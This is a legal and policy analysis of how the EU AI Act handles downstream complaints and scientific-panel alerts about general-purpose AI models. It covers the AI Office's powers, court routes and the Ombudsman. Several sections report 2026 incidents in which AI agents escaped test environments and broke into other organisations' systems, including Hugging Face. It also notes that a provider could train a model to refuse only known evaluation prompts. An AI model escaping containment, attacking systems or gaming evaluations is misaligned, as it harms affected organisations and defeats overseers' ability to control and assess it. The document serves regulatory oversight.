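Missing data would probably prevent most classification alerts. The invented laboratory published its token count and weights, but many leading laboratories publish neither, so a panel member cannot do the first calculation. Uuk reports that three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026. They argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about compute and test results. The panel can ask the AI Office to obtain the missing figures, but the office may refuse.

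A lack of paid time is another obstacle. A member could finish the classification case in a few evenings, but the risk case might take several people weeks and require money for computing. The Commission does not pay members for alerts they start themselves. The AI Office could solve this by asking the panel to examine a particular model, but the office would then choose which suspicions receive funding, and the most useful alerts concern models it has not thought to examine.

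Conflicts of interest may prevent the members who understand a case best from voting. Excluded members still belong to the panel, so a majority still requires 31 votes under the wording of Article 18.

Suppose the Commission excludes six members from the vote on the classification alert because the laboratory supports research at their institutions. Twelve others do not vote because they are travelling or do not feel qualified to judge a compute estimate. The remaining 42 members vote 30 to 12 in favour. The alert falls one vote short of the 31 it needs, although 71% of those who voted supported it. If all 54 eligible members had voted, 57% support would have been enough.

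The drafters can revise the draft and put it to another vote, since the regulation does not limit the number of votes. They can also write to the AI Office as individuals, as long as they respect their duty of confidentiality. The office could then act on its own initiative, but the two-week deadline for dealing with an alert would not apply to their letter.

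## What the AI Office must and may do with a complaint or an alert

The AI Office has two weeks to decide what to do about a complete qualified alert, but no deadline for a downstream complaint. After that first decision, almost everything it can do in response to either is optional.

### What the office has to do

On its complaints channel page, the European Commission promises to examine complaints but does not say how long this will take. It also does not promise to notify the complainant if the AI Office decides not to pursue an eligible complaint. The Finnish company that complained about missing documentation on 19 October could therefore receive its reference number and hear nothing more, without the office breaking any promise on that page.

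General EU law fills part of the gap. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people the right to have EU institutions handle their affairs within a reasonable time, and requires those institutions to give reasons for their decisions. A company could cite it in a reminder to the AI Office. But what counts as a reasonable time depends on the case, and it is debatable whether not acting on a complaint is a decision that needs reasons.

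The European Commission's 2025 regulation on the panel sets more precise rules for alerts. The office must evaluate each alert and decide whether to launch any measure under Articles 91 to 93. If it launches none, it must close the alert. Before launching one, it must inform the European Artificial Intelligence Board. The secretariat then appoints a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise the Commission on the measure.

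The deadline speeds up only the office's first decision, though the Future of Life Institute thinks this speed makes alerts particularly useful for enforcement. The office can meet the deadline by deciding to ask the provider for documents, and perhaps even by deciding to invite it to talks, since Articles 91 to 93 provide for those too. Any answers could take months. The regulation also does not limit how often the office may put off the deadline by asking the panel for more information, or set any consequence for missing it.

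The regulation does not require the office to explain why it closed an alert. It does require reasons when the office refuses a rapporteur's request for a provider's documents or a national authority's request for the panel's help. So the office must explain itself to 20 members whose request for documents it refuses, but not to 31 members who warn that a model may be dangerous. This looks like an oversight, because an explanation would take little work and would help the panel write better alerts.

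The office also does not have to tell the Board about alerts it closes, so national governments may never learn that an alert was dismissed, although they do hear of refused requests for documents.

### The powers in order

Article 90(2) of the Act provides that the Commission "may" exercise its powers after an alert. The Act has no equivalent provision for complaints.

| Power | Trigger named in the article | Main condition |
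|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, Article 89(1) | None | None |
| Structured dialogue, Articles 91 to 93 | None | None |
| Request for information, Article 91 | A request from the panel | Documentation under Articles 53 and 55, or information needed to assess compliance |
| Evaluation of the model, Article 92 | An alert on the risk ground | Prior consultation of the Board |
| Requested measures, Article 93 | None | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
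| Fine, Article 101 | None | The provider broke a rule or obstructed the Commission, intentionally or negligently |

None of these powers depends on a trigger, so the Commission can use all of them after a complaint. Since the European Union's Digital Omnibus of July 2026, the Act has expressly allowed the AI Office to use its powers after an Article 85 complaint about an AI system that the office alone supervises, such as a laboratory's own chatbot. It is striking that the legislators did not add a similar sentence for complaints about models.

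Under Article 89(1), the AI Office may take the necessary actions to check that model providers comply with the Act, including with codes of practice they have signed. This is the least visible response to a complaint. An official can compare the complaint with the provider's incident reports and with what other customers have written, without telling the provider. A complaint that seems too thin on its own may become useful when a second one arrives about the same model.

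**Structured dialogue.** The Act allows the office to hold talks with the provider before each of the three formal steps that follow. It sets no deadline for these talks and gives complainants no part in them. Talks can get quick results, and the laboratory in the Finnish case might send its documentation within days of a phone call from the office. But they can also end a case without leaving a record that the complainant or the public can see.

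Under Article 91, a Commission request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. This power suits complaints best, because a complaint alleges a breach and the power exists mainly to check for one. In the Finnish case, the Commission could ask for the current documentation, a record of changes to the model between 1 and 22 September, and any evaluation the laboratory ran before making those changes.

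It also suits classification alerts. A provider must notify the Commission if its model crosses 10^25 operations, so the Commission needs the training records to assess compliance. It suits risk alerts less well, since the panel does not have to allege a breach. But a provider of a systemic-risk model must assess the model's risks under Article 55, and the Commission can demand documentation of that assessment without suspecting a breach.

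Under Article 92, the AI Office can test a model for two purposes. It can assess compliance if the information it obtained under Article 91 was insufficient. It can also investigate the risks of a systemic-risk model, "in particular" after a risk alert, and the article does not require it to ask for documents first. A complaint about missing tests would therefore normally lead to a request for documents before a test. After the alert about the coding model that took over simulated water pumps, the office could start testing once it had consulted the Board.

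Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which the European Commission adopted in July 2026, sets rules for evaluations and proceedings. Under it, a Commission decision may give evaluators access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, up to every level of access that the provider's employees have. The provider may also have to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. With those logs, a provider could see the test prompts and train the model to refuse only those.

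The trade association CCIA Europe, which represents computer, communications and internet companies, objected to both points. In its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), the association asked the Commission to start with ordinary API access and to keep logs running, because providers of systemic-risk models need the logs to meet their own cybersecurity duty. The security argument has some merit, since an account with employee-level access and no logs would be a good target for an attacker. The final rules allow the Commission to switch off logging only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require.

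The Commission may appoint outside experts for the tests and may pick panel members without a call for applications. CCIA Europe opposed this as well, because the panel's task is to raise alerts. The two members who found the water-pump attack would know best how to reproduce it, but they would be checking their own claim. The Commission could avoid this by choosing members who did not draft the alert. Providers can submit reasoned observations if they doubt an expert's independence.

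**Requested measures.** The European Commission's *Article 93* lists three things the Commission may request:

- measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at Union level;
- restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

The first item leaves out Article 55, although the Future of Life Institute paraphrases it as measures to comply with providers' obligations in general. If a complaint shows that a laboratory never tested its systemic-risk model, the Commission cannot use this item to request the tests. It would have to evaluate the model itself, accept a commitment from the laboratory, or threaten a fine. The Finnish complaint relies on Article 53(1)(b), so it does not have this problem.

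The third item is the most drastic, yet its only condition is the general one that a measure must be necessary and appropriate. In an urgent case the Commission could therefore request a restriction before finishing an evaluation, although a court would probably expect strong evidence for it. Complainants also depend on the model. If the Commission had the laboratory's model withdrawn, the Finnish company would lose the product it was trying to make safer.

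A provider of a systemic-risk model can avoid a requested measure by offering commitments during the talks. The Commission may make these commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. It does not have to consult a complainant first.

**Fines.** The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, and a start-up with €30 million could in theory be fined €15 million, half its annual turnover. The Act gives smaller companies a lower ceiling for fines concerning AI systems, but not for fines concerning models.

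The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the rules on models, giving a deficient answer to an information request, refusing access for an evaluation, or ignoring a requested measure. Because of the last ground, a "request" under Article 93 is more than advice. The Future of Life Institute argues that the first ground also covers procedural duties, such as notifying the Commission of a systemic-risk model. That seems right, because Article 101 refers to the relevant provisions of the Act without listing them.

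The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. If the laboratory in the Finnish case sends its documentation in January 2027, the Commission could fine it for the delay until January 2032. A formal information request in 2030 would restart the five years, but the power to fine would lapse in January 2037 at the latest, not counting any time the case spends in court. Only the Commission's own actions restart the period, so lodging a complaint does not.

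These powers are broad but weaker than those the office now has over AI systems. Since July 2026 it can inspect the premises of a company whose chatbot it supervises, seal its records, and impose daily penalties until the company cooperates. Section 5 of the Act's chapter on enforcement, which covers models, includes none of these powers, and Article 101 provides only for fines. If the office suspects that OpenAI has hidden a document about ChatGPT, it can search the company's premises, but it can only request a document that concerns the underlying model alone.

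### What the final rules on proceedings kept

Fines require formal proceedings, which Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 governs. The Commission published a draft in March 2026. CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) described it as combining broad access powers with tightly structured rights of defence. The table compares the draft, as PPC Land (2026) reported it, with CCIA Europe's requests and the final text.

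| Point | Draft, March 2026 | CCIA Europe's request | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases | At least 21 days |
| Interim measures | Allowed | Delete them, or add a hearing and require a "direct and immediate" risk | Allowed |
| Complainant's views before closure | Required if the complaint led to the proceedings | Leave closure to the Commission | Required if the complaint led to the proceedings |
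| Reopening a closed case | At any time | Only on significant new evidence | By decision, for example after misleading information or a significant change in the risk |
| Provider's objections to experts | No formal right | A formal right to object | Reasoned observations |

The Commission can impose interim measures before it has opened proceedings. It can order a provider to keep a model off the market if the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage, for example to health, and if there is prima facie evidence of a breach (evidence that looks sufficient at first sight).

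CCIA Europe argued that this goes beyond the Act, which in its view allows such orders only against AI systems, and that an implementing regulation cannot create a power the Act does not contain. It said a ban could disrupt many products built on the model and might be unworkable for open-source models. It also objected that providers would have no right to be heard.

The last objection is the weakest, because Article 94 of the Act already gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation. These include a hearing before a measure is taken, or promptly afterwards if the matter is too urgent. Repeating these rights in the implementing regulation would have been clearer, but they apply anyway.

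The objection about the legal basis is stronger. The regulation rests on two provisions of the Act that empower the Commission to set out arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings on fines, but neither mentions interim orders. In *Camera Care* (1980), however, the Court of Justice held that the Commission could order interim measures in competition cases, although the regulation at the time did not mention them, because its final decisions might otherwise come too late to be effective. It is unclear whether the Court would extend this reasoning to AI models, and the first provider to receive such an order will probably raise the question.

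Because interim measures depend on a breach, they are also less useful for responding to panel alerts. The alert about the water pumps may not reveal a breach, since the provider of the coding model may have followed every rule. The AI Office would then have to argue that the safeguards were too weak to satisfy Article 55, or ask the provider to restrict the model under Article 93.

### The provider's rights beside the complainant's

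Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The provider can submit up to 50 pages, plus annexes, and obtain access to the file. It can also challenge any fine before the Court of Justice, which may reduce or cancel it.

The complainant has one right, to give its views before the Commission closes proceedings that its complaint started. Several things can prevent it from ever using that right:

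- The Commission may use its powers under Articles 91 to 93 without opening proceedings, and a case that ends at that stage needs no closing decision.
- If proceedings began with an alert or the office's own research, a company that complained about the same fault later has no say.
- The regulation sets no minimum time for the complainant's comments and does not oblige the Commission to explain why it wants to close the case.

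A company can hardly make good use of its right to comment on a closure if it doesn't know the reasons, so the Commission should at least summarise them, and a court might well require it to. If the laboratory had told the Commission that it sent its customers updated documentation in November, for example, the Finnish company could then reply that it never received any.

CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to close cases at its own discretion, based on the evidence it has. The complainant's comments do not remove that discretion, because they do not bind the Commission. They delay closure a little and sometimes add evidence that neither the Commission nor the provider would have raised.

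The panel's rapporteur and contributors, by contrast, advise the Commission while it prepares a measure, but the regulation gives the panel no say when the Commission closes proceedings that followed an alert. Panel members are also better protected than complainants. The provider's right to see the file excludes the panel's correspondence and internal documents. This exclusion should normally cover an alert, although the Commission may disclose what it needs to prove a breach. The provider's outside lawyers can see a complaint in full.

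### Going to court over inaction

If by March 2027 the Finnish company has heard nothing since it received its reference number, Article 265 (failure to act) and Article 263 (annulment of acts) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union might help it.

Under Article 265 the company would first have to formally call on the Commission to act. The Commission would then have two months to define its position. If it stayed silent, the company would have another two months to bring an action in the General Court, the EU's lower court. The court can find a failure to act only where there was a duty to act. The Commission has no duty to fine the laboratory or test its model, so the company could at most try to compel an answer to its complaint.

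The Commission can end such a case by answering. A letter saying that it will not pursue the complaint defines its position, and the company then has to sue under Article 263 instead. Under that article, a company can challenge an act that is addressed to it or concerns it directly and individually, generally within two months. The act must also have legal effects, and it is doubtful whether a letter declining to investigate has any.

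The case law supports both sides. The Austrian mobile operator max.mobil complained to the Commission that Austria was favouring a competitor. In 2005 the Court of Justice held that the operator could not challenge the Commission's letter declining to act against Austria, because the Commission was not obliged to bring proceedings. The AI Office would cite this judgment and the Act's repeated use of the word "may".

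The company could reply that the Act gives it an explicit right to complain, which max.mobil did not have under the Treaty provision it relied on. It could also argue that the AI Act contains no equivalent of the rule in the Digital Markets Act, which expressly provides that the Commission has no obligation to follow up on information from third parties. These are reasonable arguments, but a small company would have to pay to test them in court, and a judgment could take years.

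A complainant's chances in court would be better in two situations. If the AI Office rejected the complaint as ineligible, for instance because it thought a company running downloaded weights was not a downstream provider, the refusal would deny a right that the Act grants. If the Commission opened proceedings after a complaint and then closed them, there would be a formal decision, and the complainant would have a right to be heard. Even then, the court would leave the Commission wide discretion. The court could annul the closure and send the case back, but it could not order a fine.

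The panel has almost no way to sue, because it is an advisory body without legal personality and closing an alert does not change any member's legal position. Member states and the European Parliament can sue without showing that a matter concerns them individually, and they could rely on the two-week deadline, one of the few real duties in the procedure. A judgment would force the office to decide on the alert, but not to act on it. A government would also need to know that the alert existed before it could sue.

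### The European Ombudsman

The European Ombudsman investigates maladministration by EU institutions, including unexplained delay and failure to answer. The service is free, and the complainant does not need to show that an act has legal effects. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* (2026) reports that the Commission's privacy statement lists complaints to the Ombudsman among the reasons for sharing a file, so the Commission evidently expects some.

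The complainant must first have raised the matter with the Commission and must complain to the Ombudsman within two years of learning the facts. Only EU citizens, EU residents and companies with a registered office in a member state can complain. A Canadian company that sells an AI product in Europe is a downstream provider under the Act, but it could not complain to the Ombudsman without a European subsidiary.

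Panel members who are EU citizens or residents could also complain to the Ombudsman, for example about an alert the office left undecided for two months. They would have to avoid disclosing confidential information, but they would only need to identify the file and the missed deadline, because the Ombudsman can inspect the Commission's files.

The Ombudsman's recommendations do not bind the Commission, which has three months to respond to them. The Ombudsman can then report to the European Parliament. This may be enough to get an explanation from an office that has merely been slow, but it won't make the office investigate a model against its will. Complaining to the Ombudsman is still the sensible first step for the Finnish company because it costs little. The complaint does not extend the deadlines for going to court, so the company should keep track of them while it waits.

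### Competition complaints and financial warnings

EU competition law gives complainants much stronger rights. A company with a legitimate interest can complain to the Commission that another has, for example, abused a dominant position. If the Commission sees insufficient grounds to act, it must tell the company why and give it at least four weeks to respond. The company can ask for the documents behind that provisional view. If the company maintains its complaint but does not persuade the Commission, the Commission must reject the complaint by formal decision, which the company can challenge in court.

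This does not oblige the Commission to investigate every complaint. In *Automec* (1992), the EU's lower court accepted that the Commission may set priorities and reject cases of too little importance to the EU, as long as it examines the complaint carefully and gives reasons. A model provider's customer could accept the same arrangement. CCIA Europe invoked competition law when it asked for longer deadlines for providers, but opposed the far weaker right that the AI Act's rules give complainants.

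One practical argument against copying the system in full is that formal rejections take staff time, which a young office also needs for work on the most capable models. The Digital Omnibus requires that the AI Office have adequate resources, but only within the ordinary budget procedure. The Act already requires the office to answer national authorities within four months, with reasons if it declines to act. The legislators could instead extend this duty to downstream complaints, which would take less work because a short letter would usually be enough.

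The closest comparison for alerts is the European Systemic Risk Board, which the EU set up in 2010 after the financial crisis to look for dangers to the financial system as a whole. It can issue warnings and recommendations. An authority that receives a recommendation must report its response and justify any inaction. If the justification is inadequate, the Board can inform the European Parliament and the Council.

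The comparison is imperfect because a qualified alert describes a risk and need not propose a remedy, so it resembles a Systemic Risk Board warning, which carries no duty to respond. That board also consists largely of central bank governors and financial supervisors, whom other authorities would find hard to ignore even without a legal duty. The scientific panel's sixty academics and researchers have less influence of their own, so the duty to explain is more valuable to them.

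The Commission could require the AI Office to give the panel reasons for closing an alert and to report closed alerts to the Board, without asking Parliament to amend the Act. The rules on handling alerts are in the Commission's own implementing regulation, which it can change after consulting the committee of member states that gave an opinion on the original.

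## What the two routes could have shown about the 2026 incidents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out many steps on their own) had left their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. The AI Office was about to receive its enforcement powers. The companies told it about some of the incidents, and it learned of others from the press. No downstream complaint or qualified alert is publicly known to have played a part.

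### How the Commission found out

On 31 July, two days before the powers took effect, Commission officials told reporters that both companies had informed them "bilaterally" before the incidents became public (Reuters, in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* describes these briefings as voluntary. The briefings are evidence that the companies were willing to talk, but not that they would have met the Code of Practice's deadlines, because the officials did not say how long before publication the companies had informed them.

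On 7 September, according to the news agency AFP, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report about OpenAI agents that had taken over a German-language website for programmers. Outside researchers had published the case three days earlier. It is unclear from Regnier's statement whether OpenAI filed its report before or after that publication. If it was after, the Commission may have learned of the case because of the researchers.

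According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told journalists in Lisbon in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents. But she said the Commission still lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that these two companies and others sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

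Anthropic's own search for incidents supports her last point, since a company that had not looked would have had nothing to report. According to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, the company reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs, apparently because of the OpenAI case, and found three, or about one in 47,000, in which its models had entered other organisations' systems.

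### The Commission's response

In late August the AI Office sent requests for information to more than 30 companies. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen later said that the 10 or so companies with the most advanced models were asked about safety, and about 20 companies were asked about copyright and training data. The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but on 9 October Virkkunen confirmed in an interview reported by the German news agency dpa (2026) that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies.

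The safety requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one question was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned the summer's incidents, and that the office sent them after finding the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient.

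Also on 9 October, the scientific panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen. The European Commission lists three subjects: incidents in which developers lost control of models, how far people can monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. In her opening remarks, Virkkunen also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluation organisations, according to the Italian news site Punto Informatico. The experts warned her that leading laboratories were building more powerful models with inadequate security and that many incidents might go unreported. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) gives this account of the meeting, based on Euronews.

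On Friday 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. It asked about every time a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security. The European Commission says the panel contributed questions to the requests about these incidents. Punto Informatico also credits the panel with the earlier requests on security and external evaluation, but Virkkunen told the panel at the October meeting that those had already been sent.

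The panel met again on 23 November, in person for the first time. The AI Office reported on its first enforcement actions and invited members to propose topics for future work. Almost six months after their appointment, members were still largely planning, and they discussed the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

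In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing both companies' replies.

The panel therefore influenced the investigation without issuing any known alert. The office sent its questions four weeks after the panel's special meeting. If the panel had adopted an alert on 9 October, the office would have had to decide whether to act by 23 October, two weeks before it sent the questions, though it could still have taken longer to write them.

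Contributing questions worked because the AI Office already wanted to investigate. The office also had reason to welcome the help. It has around 125 staff, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, and Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, considers that far too few. An alert would matter more if the office thought a model was safe, because it would at least force the office to make a decision.

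### What public silence proves

The Commission's page on the panel and its account of the November meeting mention no qualified alert. The press reports on the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic mention no downstream complaint. This proves little, because alerts and complaints can both stay confidential.

Suppose an observer thought there was a 30% chance that the panel had adopted an alert by late November, and expected the public to hear of one alert in five. If she had heard of none, she should lower her estimate only to about 26%.

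There is slightly better evidence that no alert led to the November questions. In its account of the panel's November meeting, the Commission described alerting as part of the panel's role but credited the panel only with contributing questions. The Commission would have had good reason to mention an alert, since it would have shown the new system at work, but it might have kept quiet to protect the investigation.

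The lack of reports about complaints is even harder to interpret, because most companies that build on a model can prove little beyond missing documentation. If one had complained about that in September, journalists covering hacking by AI agents would have had no reason to notice.

### Whether the Act covers models still in testing

OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their models when the agents got out, and the Act largely exempts testing. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a developer places a model on the market or puts it into service. Hardwareluxx notes that the exemption does not cover tests under real-world conditions. Article 3(63), as quoted in Springlex's *Preamble Recitals*, also excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they are placed on the market from the definition of a general-purpose AI model.

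A Commission official told Euronews anonymously that the office "won't enforce in the testing phase." The official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform that OpenAI's agents attacked. Regnier had already said on the record that the Commission can enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affects the internal market. According to Euronews, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory.

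Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, disagrees. He told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" and that it is a stretch to treat an agent's escape as the company putting it into service. Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament also argue that the current rules do not cover the testing phase. They want the EU to revive its plans for AI liability rules, and a gap in the Act helps their case, but Benifei helped to negotiate the text, so his reading deserves some weight.

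Scannell's reading fits the Act's wording better. The Act's duties for models depend on whether the provider has placed the model on the market, which means supplying it commercially. An agent that breaks into a company affects the market, but nobody has supplied it to anyone. The exception for real-world testing helps the Commission little, because Article 3(57) defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended these break-ins. The comparison with a virus is a good argument for having such a rule, but weaker evidence that the legislators wrote one.

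The Commission's stronger arguments do not depend on the effects of the escape. Article 55(1)(b) requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from "the development" of those models, as well as from their sale and use. Bloomberg's sources seem to have this duty in mind when they suggest that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A provider could answer that the duty begins only once a model is on the market, but then the word "development" would cover very little.

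A second argument relies on the Commission's guideline that versions from the same large pre-training run count as one model. If the model that escaped came from the same run as a product already on sale, it was arguably already on the market when the provider tested it. The AI Office can check the training records to see whether they came from the same run.

The hardest case is a model that its developer never intends to sell. According to Andrš (2026), OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack found that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role. Andrš argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that such models may still fall under the Act. Recital 97 gives this view some support, because it exempts a company's purely internal use of its own model only if that use is not essential for providing a product or service to others and does not affect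 people's rights. The exemption might not cover a model that writes much of the code for a commercial chatbot, but it probably would cover one used only for security research, unless the model's break-ins exposed people's personal data.

The dispute has not stopped the information requests. Both companies have systemic-risk models on the EU market and must secure them, so the AI Office can ask how they contain their models whether or not the escapes fall under the Act. If the Commission fined either company for an escape, it would have to defend its reading of the Act in court.

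Complaints and alerts may both be unavailable for a model still in development. A downstream complaint must allege a breach, so it fails if the exemption applies. An alert doesn't require a breach, but it must concern a general-purpose AI model, and the definition may exclude models still in development. The panel could avoid this problem by testing the provider's released models. If one of them also tried to leave its test environment, the panel could name that model in the alert and describe the internal incident as supporting evidence.

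### Who would notice four kinds of failure

A complaint or an alert supplements self-reporting when it adds facts to a case the provider has reported. It bypasses self-reporting when the provider has told the AI Office nothing or has given it false information. The table applies this distinction to four cases, and its last column lists circumstances in which self-reports, complaints and alerts would probably all fail.

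| Case | Would the provider notice? | Would a downstream company? | Would the panel? | What a complaint or alert could do | Where all three fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape during internal testing | Yes, if it checks its logs | Rarely | Usually only after publication | An alert supplements | Nobody checks the logs |
| Harmful failure in a downstream product | Often late | Yes, usually first | Only if the fault is widespread | A complaint supplements or bypasses | Several systems cause the harm together |
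| Undeclared systemic-risk model | Yes, unless it miscounts | Rarely | Yes, if enough data are public | An alert bypasses | The model never leaves the company |
| False safety claim | Some of its staff would | For claims about behaviour | For claims about behaviour | Both can bypass | The claim concerns internal practice |

### An escape during internal testing

A downstream company would normally learn of an escape from the news, because the model under test is not part of its product. If it then complained, it would only be repeating news the AI Office had already read.

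A company that the agent attacked knows more. Hugging Face would arguably have standing to complain about OpenAI if Hugging Face offers AI products that contain other companies' models, even if none of those models is OpenAI's. The operator of a website that anyone can edit would have no standing unless it also provided an AI system. Either may see that someone has broken in but be unable to tell whether it was a person or an agent, or whose agent it was.

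The panel could contribute most once several incidents are known. Each provider reports only its own incidents, whereas Virkkunen listed cases at several developers and evaluators. Panel members might find that agents from three companies had escaped through a similar weakness in their test environments. An alert could then warn about a fourth company's models if its test environment still has that weakness. This would give the Commission part of the overall view that Virkkunen said it lacked. But panel members have no right to see incident reports, so the AI Office would have to share them.

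If a company discovers an escape and hides it, its employees are the most likely people to tell the AI Office. They would use the whistleblower tool because they cannot lodge a downstream complaint. Panel members would probably not know about the escape. If the company never checks its logs, its employees will have nothing to report.

### A harmful failure in a downstream product

Suppose a pharmacy chain sells an assistant for patients that runs on an AI laboratory's model. After an update, the assistant starts recommending wrong doses, and several patients need hospital treatment. The chain hears from patients within days, but the laboratory sees only ordinary questions about medicines until the chain reports the problem.

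If the laboratory then reports a serious incident, a complaint can add the patients' conversations and the results from before the update. If the laboratory instead blames the chain's instructions to the model and reports nothing, a complaint can still reach the AI Office directly. The Office can then see when the chain gave its warning and that the laboratory filed no report.

The chain has another reason to hesitate besides its dependence on the laboratory. A complaint records when the chain first knew about the wrong doses, and injured patients might later use that date against it in court. A company that kept selling the assistant for two weeks after the first report may prefer to settle the matter privately with the laboratory.

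The panel is a poor route for a fault in one product, because the risk has to be at Union level. It becomes useful if researchers find that the update makes the model give wrong doses in many companies' products across several countries. Panel members could then test the model directly, without waiting for any of those companies to complain.

Complaints and alerts both work badly when no single system is at fault. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, give the example of pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to one another and raised prices without explicit agreement. They criticise the Commission's draft guidance on incidents with high-risk systems for assuming that each incident has one cause. The same problem arises with models. If shopping agents built on three laboratories' models drive up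 prices together, each laboratory may find that its model behaves as designed. A downstream company would have no breach to allege, and the panel would have to explain which model poses the risk. The panel could name all three, but each provider could reply that its model is harmless without the other two.

### An undeclared systemic-risk model

A provider that trains a model beyond the compute threshold without notifying the Commission will probably not submit a Model Report or report serious incidents for that model either, because doing so would reveal that it considers the model to have systemic risk. The Commission could therefore receive no later reports on the model.

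This is the clearest case for a panel alert, which can rest on an estimate from published data and needs nothing from the provider. A downstream company rarely has the figures. It may notice that the model performs as well as the most advanced ones, but the public test results already show that.

The panel may not look for such models soon. Its members include specialists in measuring compute, but the areas of initial work that the Commission listed after the November meeting include neither compute nor classification. Answers to the August requests about training data could help with compute estimates if they give the amount of text, but the office would have to pass them on to the panel.

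Neither the panel nor downstream companies can examine an internal model, because nobody outside the company can query it and the company need not publish anything about its size. If the research exemption covers the model, the company may not have to notify the Commission, although the Hugging Face attack suggests that internal models can do harm well before anyone sells them. The office can still ask about internal models in its requests to companies with other models on the market, as it did in November when it asked about all containment breaches.

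### A false safety claim

Suppose a laboratory publishes claims that a new model refuses 99% of requests for help with hacking and that outside experts tested it before release.

Anyone with access to the model can check the first claim. If it were true, 200 comparable requests would produce about two failures, and the chance of ten or more would be less than 1 in 10,000. A downstream company could include such a result in a complaint, and panel members could put it in an alert if the failures pointed to a concrete risk at Union level. The laboratory would reply that its own requests were different or that it has since updated the model, so the AI Office would have to ask for the original test set.

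The false figure is not necessarily a breach by itself, because Articles 53 to 55 do not regulate press releases. The complaint is much stronger if the laboratory repeated the figure in the documentation it must give downstream companies under Article 53(1)(b). A laboratory can be fined for giving a false figure in reply to a formal request for information.

The second claim is about what happened inside the laboratory, which nobody can learn from the model's answers. The outside experts know what happened, but they may have signed confidentiality agreements. Someone who worked on the tests, or who knows that they never took place, could use the whistleblower tool. The AI Office can also ask companies directly, and Virkkunen said in Lisbon that it had asked the largest ones how they use external experts. It can compare their answers with what the experts say.

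Claims about a model are hardest to check when few people can use it. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that by May 2026 the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model without agreeing on access, while OpenAI had offered access to one of its models. The Commission has had the legal power to demand access since August. But the New Indian Express reports that the EU took months to gain access to Mythos for testing after American export control orders, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. During such a delay, panel members without access could not test a false claim about the model's safeguards, and a downstream company could do so only if it were one of the laboratory's few chosen partners.
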